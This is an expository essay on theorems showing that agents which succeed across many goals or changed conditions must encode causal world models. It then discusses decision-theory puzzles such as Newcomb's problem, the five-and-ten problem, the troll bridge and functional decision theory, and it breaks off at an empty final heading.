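An early attempt to prove what a successful agent must know was the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem proves much less than its title suggests. It shows only that some optimal regulator acts as a fixed function of the system's state, and this function may be trivial. In a house that is always too cold, "keep the heating on" is an optimal rule, but it isn't a model of the house in the ordinary sense. To conclude that an agent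 knows more than this, we have to assume that it succeeds in more situations.

### Good decisions under changed conditions

Richens and Everitt study an agent that makes a single decision. They describe the task with a causal influence diagram, a causal network with one node for the decision, one for the utility and the rest for the environment. The agent may see some of the environment's variables before it chooses. Its *regret* is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own.

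The environment then changes. A *local intervention* transforms one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for instance by fixing its value, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. A *mixture* performs each of several local interventions with a given probability. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions. In the paper's example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. She has to rank them by risk straight away, without first making random decisions to see how they turn out.

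Suppose an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks, the agent's choices then determine the causal network and the network's probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never sees. They prove this by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

For example, suppose a nurse predicts whether a patient will have a fever, and scores 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Infected patients have an 80% chance of fever and others have a 30% chance. An observer who doesn't know these figures can work them out from what she would predict on various imaginary wards:

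1. On a ward where somebody has infected every patient, she predicts a fever.
2. Now suppose a share p of these patients have also taken a drug that always prevents fever. The chance of fever is (1 − p) × 0.8, so she switches to "no fever" when p passes 3/8.
3. The observer knows p, so he can solve (1 − 3/8) × q = 1/2 for the unknown chance q, which is 0.8.
4. On a ward where somebody has cured every infection, she predicts "no fever". The observer adds a share p of patients who have had an injection that always causes fever. She switches at p = 2/7, which gives a chance of 0.3 without infection.

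The two answers differ, so infection affects fever. If infection and fever were associated only through a common cause, infecting or curing the patients would not change the chance of fever, and the two answers would be the same.

An observer learns less from a nurse who makes small mistakes. If her regret can be as large as 0.1, she might switch anywhere between p = 0.31 and p = 0.44 on the first ward, and the observer can only place the 80% figure between 73% and 89%. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regrets, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret. The recovered model may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can find a low-regret policy after every such change.

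The words "almost all" exclude some finely balanced cases. If a variable changes only how widely an outcome varies, not its average, it may never affect the best decision, in which case the agent's choices can't reveal it.

This theorem shows that a successful agent must know the effects of interventions. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that observations alone almost never determine these effects, but each of the nurse's predictions is about the effect of an intervention. However, her predictions don't determine hindsight counterfactuals. Y copies a fair coin in model A and combines the coin with X in model B, yet an agent that predicts Y under every change to X and Y would make the same choices in both. The models give different predictions only if the changes can also fix the coin. With the coin fixed at 1, Y is 1 in model A whatever X is, but in model B it is 1 only if X is 0.

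The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which limits its use for planning. The nurse's task qualifies because her prediction doesn't cause a fever, but choosing a treatment would not qualify. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such decisions, because the restriction mainly simplifies their proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up with that claim as its title, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

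### Goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions change the state of their environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), called a transition probability. These probabilities stay the same while the agent's goals vary. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

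The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may also require a certain action. A sequential goal combines several of these sub-goals in a set order, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

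A *goal-conditioned* agent takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can calculate an estimate of every transition probability P from the policy of such an agent, with an error of at most

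√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

In a simple example, a machine is either off or on. Pressing "start" when it is off turns it on with probability 0.7, and pressing "stop" always turns it off. The agent has to make ten attempts to start the machine, stopping it each time it turns on. Before the attempts, the agent presses a button to choose its goal. Pressing "start" means that at most k of the ten attempts must work, and pressing "stop" means that more than k must work. This first press doesn't count as an attempt.

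| k | Chance that at most k attempts work | Chance that more than k work | Best pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than k |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |

The observer raises k from 0 and sees the agent change its pledge at 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. Any true value between about 0.645 and 0.741 would have led to the same change, and longer series of attempts would narrow this range. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might change its pledge at 6, 7 or 8, because at k = 6 and k = 7 the worse pledge is more than half as likely to be kept as the better one.

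Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, since each attempt takes two sub-goals and the pledge is another. For a true probability of 0.7, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

An agent that succeeds at goals of depth 201 only a tenth as often as it could has the same guarantee of accuracy as a perfect agent at depth 21. For nearly perfect agents and deep goals, the error shrinks faster than the figures in the table, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

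The procedure can miss rare events. If the chance of success on each attempt is below about 6.7%, the best pledge for ten attempts is "at most k successes" even when k is 0, so the observer can't distinguish a 1% chance from no chance. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure on simulated agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As the depth of the goals increased from 10 to 600, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 for the agents with the most experience, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for those with the least. These are errors in probabilities that averaged at least 0.2, since each action had at most five possible outcomes. The procedure worked reasonably well even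 though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the researchers had built the agents to plan with a learned model, so the experiment tests the extraction procedure, not whether agents built without such a model acquire the same knowledge.

### Why one step is not enough

The formula gives no useful bound at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no such bound exists for an agent that only has to reach a target at the next step. Their proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal for every target, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any transition probabilities.

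The conclusion doesn't depend on exact ties. Suppose a power surge determines the machine's next state nine times in ten, whichever button the agent presses.

| Environment, with the machine off | Chance it is on after "start" | Chance it is on after "stop" | Best press if the goal is "on next" | k at which the ten-attempt pledge changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surges | 0.70 | 0 | Start | 7 |
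| Surges that turn it on | 0.97 | 0.90 | Start | 10 |
| Surges that turn it off | 0.07 | 0 | Start | 1 |

A one-step agent presses "start" in all three environments and is right each time. It needs to know which button makes the target more likely, but not how likely the target is. The agent with ten attempts has to pledge differently in each environment, so its policy must depend on that probability.

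Length is only one way to do this. The nurse makes one prediction at a time, but an observer can still recover the 80% figure from her choices by adjusting the share of patients on the fever drug. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses bets for the same purpose. His agent chooses between a bet on some future event and a lottery with a known chance λ of winning. If it switches from the bet to the lottery at λ = 0.7, the event has a probability of 0.7. In each of these proofs, the agent has to compare an unknown probability with something the observer can adjust, whereas a one-step agent only compares unknown probabilities with each other.

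### One reward function

Comparisons are still a kind of knowledge, and Harwood, Faustino and Altair measured how much. Their paper, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026, originally titled *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*), considers an agent with a fixed reward for each state and a policy that assigns one action to each state. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ such policies. An observer initially knows nothing about the transition probabilities, which the paper represents by a uniform distribution over all possible environments. The paper calculates how much the observer learns about the environment from being told which policy is optimal.

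In an environment with n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, as long as the rewards aren't all equal. If one policy is optimal, a second policy can be made optimal by swapping the effects of their two actions in each state where they differ. This swap doesn't change the volume of a set of environments, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties have probability zero, so learning which of the mⁿ policies is optimal narrows the possibilities to one part in mⁿ.

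For the two-button machine, this comes to 2 bits. For 20 states and five actions it is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities, each of which could have infinitely many decimal places. The result holds for total, discounted and average rewards, and even for a single step if the agent might start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem about one-step agents. An observer who learns that "start" is the best way to turn the machine on can rule out half of all environments, but the chance that "start" works could still be almost anything.

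The number of bits depends on what the observer already believes. If he knew that "stop" never turns the machine on, he would expect "start" to be the best way to turn it on, and he would learn nothing from finding out that it is. The theorem also requires a perfectly optimal agent, and Harwood and colleagues leave open how much an almost optimal policy reveals.

### Average performance, hidden states and hindsight

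Real agents often act partly at random and do badly at some tasks, so a guarantee about every goal may be too much to assume. Nayebi assumes only that the agent's average regret is low over a set of pledges like those above. When the two pledges have chances of success 1/2 + d and 1/2 − d, an agent that makes the worse pledge with probability w falls short of the best possible chance by a fraction

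w × 4d / (1 + 2d).

At k = 6 in the first table, d is 0.15, and an agent that chooses wrongly a quarter of the time loses about 11.5% of its best chance. If the average loss is small, the agent can't often choose wrongly when one pledge is clearly better, so its choices still reveal the transition probabilities approximately. But the guarantee covers only the average error over all transitions, so the estimate for a particular one may be badly wrong.

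Nayebi also drops the assumption that the agent sees the whole state. Suppose the machine starts 10% of the time with a worn part and 90% of the time with a new one, but the control panel looks the same either way. The agent must bet on whether the machine will start. If the two cases are equally common, an agent that forgets whether an engineer replaced the part wins half its bets, while one that remembers wins 90%. Nayebi proves more generally that any agent whose memory merges two histories that call for opposite, confident bets must lose a definite amount. A successful agent must therefore remember such differences, though it can forget any that never affect its bets.

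All these results concern what will follow from an action. Nayebi shows that if we also assume that choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the recovered transition probabilities describe the effects of interventions. He also proves that these probabilities don't in general determine hindsight counterfactuals, even if the agent is optimal. They do when every action has only one possible result. But suppose X is the agent's action, Y is the next state and the coin is tossed again at every step. An agent could then achieve every goal as often as possible without knowing whether model A or model B is true.

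An agent that sees the full state doesn't need hindsight to perform perfectly here, because no other background factor persists from one step to the next. If one did, it would be a hidden part of the state, and Nayebi's memory theorem would apply. Even then, the agent would only need to remember the result and predict from it, not work out what another action would have done.

### How the range of goals determines the knowledge

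Marschak pointed out that the knowledge an agent needs depends on the decision it faces. The same is true of families of goals. An agent with a single reward function needs to know which action is best in each state. An agent that must achieve many different goals through long sequences of steps needs to know the transition probabilities.

An agent needs to know still more to adapt to a changed environment. Suppose the state has two features, X and Y, and X influences Y within the same step. Richens and colleagues observe that an agent can plan perfectly for every goal if it knows how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action. It usually can't tell from these probabilities whether X influences Y or Y influences X. But it has to know this, as the nurse does, to keep choosing well after somebody interferes with X.

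The range of goals also matters to a dispute that *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* describes. One view is that training an agent to maximise reward will produce a good internal model as a by-product. The other is that reward training preserves only the information the policy needs, so a faithful model has to come from training the agent to predict its observations. The theorems support the second view for an agent with one fixed reward, since it need not know more than its policy requires. They make the first view much more plausible when training covers many long-range goals, because the policy then requires nearly complete knowledge of the transitions.

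### Whether the knowledge is in the agent

Each of these proofs shows that an observer can calculate something from an agent's choices, but the agent may not represent or use it. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* makes this point about a repaired version of Conant and Ashby's theorem. An optimal regulator is equivalent to one that reconstructs the system's state and then acts on the reconstruction, but it doesn't have to reconstruct the state itself. Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit. They prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

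An agent for the two-button machine could make its pledges by following a printed card with the rule "press stop if k is 6 or less, and start if k is 7 or more". Its pledges would be optimal for ten attempts, though 0.7 appears nowhere on the card. The observer calculates 0.7 from the binomial distribution and the assumption that the agent is competent. If he used the same procedure on a broken agent that always presses "stop", he would conclude the machine nearly always starts.

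The gap is even wider for an agent with one reward function. "Always press start" carries the full n log₂ m bits in any environment where it is optimal, even though the rule is as simple as "keep the heating on". The bits measure what the observer learns from being sure the rule is optimal.

One reply is that no card could cover a wide enough range of goals. With 20 states and five actions, a goal can specify any subset of the 100 state-action pairs, which gives about 10³⁰ one-step goals alone. An agent can't store an answer to each, so if it does well at long sequences of such goals, it must compute its answers, and the obvious way is to use the transition probabilities. This makes an internal model plausible but doesn't prove that there is one. The proof itself uses far fewer goals, and for series of 100 attempts, a table with about 200,000 entries would cover all 2,000 transitions.

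The theorems are more convincing as limits on what an agent can achieve without the relevant information. If an agent's design and experience fit two environments that call for different choices, it can't be sure of doing well in both, whatever goes on inside it. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to generalise depends on its ability to learn how its environment works. They also say there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is true if it means that an agent needs the information. But engineers usually call an agent model-free when it has no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions, and the proof doesn't rule out a capable agent of that kind.

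To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers can alter what seems to be its internal representation of the world and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this test can be circular, because expecting a sensible response to such changes comes close to assuming that the agent already has a causal model. An observer who sees only an agent's choices may also never discover how much it knows, because an agent with an accurate model will still fail at its goals if it plans badly.

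## Thought experiments: agents that reason about their own actions

An agent with an accurate model of its world uses the model to compare several actions, although it will take only one. If it knows itself well, it may be able to predict which one, and then it has to work out what would happen if it did something it knows it won't do. McCarthy's robot avoids this difficulty by treating its own outputs as free variables. Philosophers and AI researchers have invented thought experiments to find out what goes wrong when an agent uses everything it knows, including what it knows about its own choice.

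### Savage's table

Discussions usually start with an example that Leonard Savage published in 1954. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be bad. Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, lists the cook's options in a table and gives each consequence a sample utility, shown here in brackets.

| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is bad |
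|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (6) | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed (1) |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (4) | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (3) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (2) | Five-egg omelette (5) |

If the egg is good with probability p, the acts have expected utilities of 1 + 5p, 3 + p and 5 − 3p. They tie at p = 1/2. Above that the cook should use the bowl, and below it she should throw the egg away. (She minds washing up so much that the saucer is never her only best choice.)

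Every entry in the table is an action conditional. The top right entry means that if the egg was bad and the cook broke it into the bowl, she would have no omelette. Savage tried to do without such statements by defining an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. Shaffer objects that a cook who knew nothing about causes couldn't tell which function "break it into the bowl" is. For all she knew, the eggs might turn to gold or fly away. The objection seems right, because even with Savage's definition the cook needs causal knowledge to fill in the table.

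Shaffer goes further and argues that nobody has a coherent way to assign probabilities to these conditionals, so decision theory is an inadequate model of planning. One reason is David Lewis's proof that, except in trivial cases, the probability of a conditional can't always equal the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a). Shaffer's conclusion seems too pessimistic, since a structural causal model supplies P(o | do(a)) for each act, which is a different quantity from P(o | a). The remaining difficulty is finding the right model.

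The table also assumes that p is the same in every row. That is reasonable for eggs, because the cook's choice neither changes the egg nor gives her evidence about it. Decision theorists disagree about what to do when an act is evidence about a state that it doesn't affect.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this kind in 1969. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. Yesterday, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the closed box.

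*Evidential* decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability and ranks an act by

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o), summed over the outcomes o.

*Causal* decision theory instead uses the probability that the outcome would follow if the agent performed the act. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, write it as

U(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) × u(o),

where a □→ o stands for "if I were to do a, then o would happen". Gibbard and Harper start from the thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask this about each act she considers.

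Let p be the probability that the closed box is full, and let utility equal dollars.

| Choice | Evidential expected utility | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 1,000,000p |
| Both boxes | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |

The evidential theory favours one box by a wide margin, and would still favour it as long as the predictor was right more than 50.05% of the time. The causal theory favours both boxes by $1,000, whatever the value of p.

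Gibbard and Harper's formula assumes that each act has one definite outcome that would follow from it, which isn't true if chance intervenes. Lewis's 1981 version doesn't need this assumption. His agent works out the value of each act under each hypothesis about how outcomes depend on her acts, then averages these values, weighted by her confidence in each hypothesis. In Newcomb's problem the two hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty, and the answer is the same as before. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls that Lewis thought causal decision theorists differed mainly "in matters of emphasis and formulation", though Rabinowicz himself found this too generous to the rival versions.

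Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives two arguments for taking both boxes. First, whatever the closed box contains, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both than by taking only the closed box. Second, if she could see inside the closed box, she would take both whatever she saw, so she should do now what she knows she would do with better information. The obvious reply is that people who reason this way nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1 million.

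*Two-boxing is irrational* disputes the conditionals themselves. An agent who hasn't made up her mind has good reason to think "if I were to take both, I would get only $1,000", because that is what she expects to find if she takes both. In this conditional the past varies with the act, as it does in the claim that if Bob hadn't fired, the captain wouldn't have signalled. A causal theorist will deny that such a conditional should guide the agent's choice.

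A second case seems to count against the evidential theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get this cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion, then 10.8% of smokers and 89.2% of non-smokers avoid cancer, so the evidential formula gives $109,000 for smoking and $892,000 for abstaining. A person who follows it gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that they have the lesion.

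Defenders of the evidential theory reply that she can feel her craving and infer from it that she probably has the lesion. Lighting a cigarette then gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same defence leads an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Ahmed's bets

The philosopher Arif Ahmed holds that agents need no causal beliefs to choose. In his view, they need to know only how likely each outcome is, given that they act in a certain way. Kment discusses two bets that Ahmed uses to argue against the causal theory.

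In the first thought experiment, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. She has to decide whether to raise her arm, and her choice is also a bet on whether yesterday's state of the world guaranteed that she would keep it down.

| | The past guaranteed "arm down" | The past did not guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
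| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Given determinism, the agent can be sure that she will lose $1 if she raises her arm and win $1 if she keeps it down. The evidential formula gives the same figures. But her choice can't affect yesterday, so the causal formula gives yesterday's state the same probability p under both options. The expected value is then 11p − 1 dollars for raising her arm and 11p − 10 dollars for keeping it down. Under the causal theory she should raise her arm and take a certain loss, because raising it is worth $9 more at any fixed p.

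The second bet concerns a deterministic law L. A physicist is nearly certain that L is true, and she gains one unit of utility if she asserts something true. Suppose L is true and she asserts it. On Lewis's account, the closest world in which she denies L has almost the same past as ours, and it takes a small miracle to get from that past to her denial. The miracle violates L, so her denial is true in that world. By such reasoning, the causal formula never rates asserting L above denying it, however good her evidence for L.

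A causal theorist could drop the miracles and hold the laws fixed while letting the past differ slightly. This version handles both bets, but Kment constructs a variant of the first bet in which it also recommends a sure loss. He concludes that Ahmed has found a real fault in the causal theory, but not that agents can do without causal beliefs. He proposes that an agent should evaluate an act evidentially on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine what she does, and causally on the opposite assumption. She should then average the two results, weighting each by how likely she thinks its assumption is.

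Ahmed's wider claim seems to hold for the invented drug population. An official who follows evidential decision theory needs the probability that a patient survives given that *she* orders the drug for everyone. Her order is no evidence that any particular patient is resistant, so that probability is 25%, not the 74% survival rate from the files. If she has the correct probabilities for her own acts, she doesn't need separate causal beliefs.

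But she can't get that 25% from the files alone. She has to know how the doctors chose their patients or run a trial. A program that learns to predict sequences faces the same problem when it treats its own actions as evidence. So Ahmed may be right about what an agent needs at the moment of choice, but causal knowledge is still the usual way to get it when nobody has yet taken the action for the agent's reasons.

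### Why an agent should compare options at all

Both theories assume an agent that lists some actions, estimates what it would get from each, and takes the one with the highest estimate. In 2009 the AI researcher Anna Salamon called this a "could/would/should" agent and asked why an agent should have that form. People, some animals, chess programs and scheduling software consider alternatives, while rivers and thermostats affect the world without doing so. The range of agents with this form suggests that it is useful, but it isn't obvious why.

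Salamon argues that the agent is a physical system like any other, and so rejects the view that it really faces several open possibilities and should pick the best. If the agent is deterministic, it goes through a single sequence of steps, some of which we call "examining alternatives". All but one of its estimates describe what would happen if it did something that its own workings rule out.

The definition also doesn't require the estimates to be accurate. A program that assigns a value of 5 to taking $5 and 0 to taking $10 is still a could/would/should agent. It takes the $5 and the payoff matches its estimate, so it never gets evidence that its estimate for the $10 was wrong.

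Agents probably compare estimates for different actions partly because they face a wide range of tasks. An agent with too many goals to cover on a printed card has to compute its choices, and comparing estimates is a convenient way to do that. This explains why the method is common, but not what makes an estimate correct for an action the agent will never take.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can undervalue the $10 even if its designer was not careless. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that valid reasoning from complete knowledge can lead an agent to the same estimates as the program's.

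The agent is a program that has access to its own source code. It can take either $5 or $10, and its payoff is the amount it takes. Before choosing, it spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". It takes $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and $10 otherwise.

Let P be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

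1. Suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes 5.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take 10. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent knows its own code, so it can prove this too.
5. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system of this kind that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
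6. So P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes 5.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. It uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P". If S has a proof, the system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. From S and the fact that S has a proof, it can prove P. By step 4, P is then true. So if S has a proof, P is true, which is what S means. We have therefore proved S, so S has a proof, and P follows.

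The agent has made no logical error, since P is true. But "if I take 10, I get a million" is also true, because the agent doesn't take 10. The agent goes wrong by using the "if" of standard logic where it needs an action conditional. In a structural causal model, the payoff is a function of the amount taken. Setting that amount to 10 gives a payoff of 10 regardless of the agent's code, as it would in one of McCarthy's Cartesian counterfactuals.

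Whoever wrote that model had already separated the agent from its surroundings, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work. People who describe the problem are outside it and can imagine replacing the agent with a different one, but the agent is part of the world that its theory describes. Humans somehow manage to reason about actions they know they won't take. A woman who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still sees that taking it would leave her with less money.

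The program is arguably badly designed, because it never tries to get as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider a program that searches through proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one that ranks the two actions. In this simple world it takes the $10, because the sensible proof, which calculates the payoffs, is very short. But if the payoffs are harder to calculate, the shortest proof may be one that skips the calculation and uses Löb's theorem.

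### Attempts at repair

Giving the agent probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, the conditional probability of any outcome given that it does is 0/0, which is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the probability defined, but it can still mislead the agent. Suppose an agent always takes the left path, which is worth $5, unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. If that happens, it goes right, collects $10 and then breaks something worth $100. Given that it goes right, it should expect to lose $90. So it always chooses left, even though an undamaged agent that went right would get $10.

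A learning agent can make the same mistake. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* concerns agents that get their probabilities from a kind of market, in which simulated traders bet on mathematical statements and gain influence when they are right. A trader can bet that some action would turn out badly. If the agent avoids the action because of that bet, the trader loses no money and can make the same bet next time. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposes judging the traders by their predictions about the action the agent actually takes, but thinks the problem will probably remain.

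The agent could instead take every action occasionally at random. If it can't predict when it will do so, it gets real evidence about actions it would otherwise avoid. However, an action may have different results when it is a random exception. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read her character perfectly. If she steals only in rare random trials, the interviewer may overlook it, and she learns that stealing benefits her. But she wouldn't get the job if she stole routinely.

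Another repair for the five-and-ten problem is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it won't take an action takes that action immediately. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent can then never prove that it will leave the $10 behind, so it can't use that result in the false proof that taking the $10 gives nothing.

### The troll bridge

*Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a case that defeats the chicken rule. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a stupid reason, which in the first version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, the explosion −10 and staying away 0. The agent uses the usual axioms of arithmetic and takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff. It reasons as follows:

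1. Suppose I cross, and suppose there is a proof that crossing gives −10.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing gives something better. So my logic proves two different payoffs for the same act, which means it is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, crossing gives −10.

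The agent doesn't cross the bridge. Its caution is understandable, because no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe. Strangely, however, it becomes *certain* that the bridge would explode, reasoning as though crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent.

Eisenstat's argument also works against an agent that maximises evidential expected utility and uses a probabilistic chicken rule, taking any action to which it gives probability zero. Weighing risks ought to help, because if an agent thinks its logic is inconsistent with probability q, crossing has an expected utility of 10(1 − q) − 10q, which is positive whenever q is below 1/2. But in this version the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent concludes from a similar proof that crossing gives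 −10, whatever probability it gives to the rule coming into play. It would refuse to cross for a prize of 10 even if the explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

Experience doesn't necessarily help either. An agent of the market type may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on every crossing, until it finds the proof and stops. An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't prove anything, so this argument doesn't apply to it. It may avoid the bridge after some bad luck, but if it starts out optimistic, it keeps crossing.

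One commenter on the post defended the cautious agent by arguing that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply used an analogy with chess, in which a player has to work out what follows from a move before she can call it insane. If she starts by assuming that only a lunatic would make the move and that a lunatic would play the rest of the game badly, she may reject a good move just because she never makes it. The analogy is persuasive as a rule for evaluating actions, but it doesn't show how to build an agent that can cross the bridge.

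### Functional decision theory

In causal decision theory, an agent imagines a different physical act and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause. In Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory*, the agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function, imagines a different output, and lets everything that depends on that output change too.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a good model of the agent, so her prediction and the agent's act both depend on the same function. If the function's output is "one box", the closed box is full with probability 0.99 and the expected utility is $990,000. If it is "both", the expected utility is $11,000. Evidential decision theory gives the same figures, but it gets them by treating the act as evidence about the prediction, while this agent works out what follows from each output of the function. In the smoking lesion problem,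 the lesion that causes cancer doesn't depend on how anybody decides, so the agent holds it fixed and smokes.

In another of their examples, a driver finds a man dying in the desert. She will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 once he is safe, and her judgment is 99% accurate. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing. But if dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a man who would pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while a man who wouldn't pay can expect to lose $990,000.

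| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | After reaching the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential (standard form) | One box | Don't smoke | Don't pay |
| Causal | Both boxes | Smoke | Don't pay |
| Functional | One box | Smoke | Pay |

The theory's main weakness is that it requires imagining a different output from the agent's decision function, when that output is mathematically necessary. This is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336, and nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a diagram of everything that depends on its decision function. They acknowledge that no general method exists for learning such a diagram from observation and experiment, although one exists for causal diagrams. Given the diagram, the agent in the five-and-ten problem would take the $10, but the diagram would already contain the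 separation between choice and consequences that the original agent lacked.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from how much their agent wins in invented cases, so their argument depends on what such cases can prove. Whoever invents a case stipulates its facts, so we can calculate exactly what a rule recommends in it. One consistent case is enough to refute the claim that a rule never recommends a certain loss over a certain gain, as Ahmed's first bet does for the causal theory. The lesion and the hitchhiker also show that two rules can differ even when they agree about every ordinary purchase or bet.

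Winning is weaker evidence for a decision rule than it seems, because an author can invent a case to favour any rule. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, which wins if a predictor pays people for following it. They consider that case unfair because the predictor rewards the method of deciding, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice. A causal theorist will answer that the agent's present choice can't earn her the million, since the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. More detail about the boxes won't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice by how people who make it usually fare or by how much it adds to what is already there.

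Intuition doesn't settle whether functional decision theory is right, either. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and full, an agent that follows the theory still leaves the $1,000 behind. Most people find this absurd, but many find it obviously right to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares point out has the same structure. They suspect that the vivid details of each story affect our judgement. Thought experiments also don't show how common good predictors are, so an engineer who wants to know whether a planning program needs functional decision theory has to find out whether anyone can predict the program well enough to act on the prediction.

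### Whether counterfactuals can justify themselves

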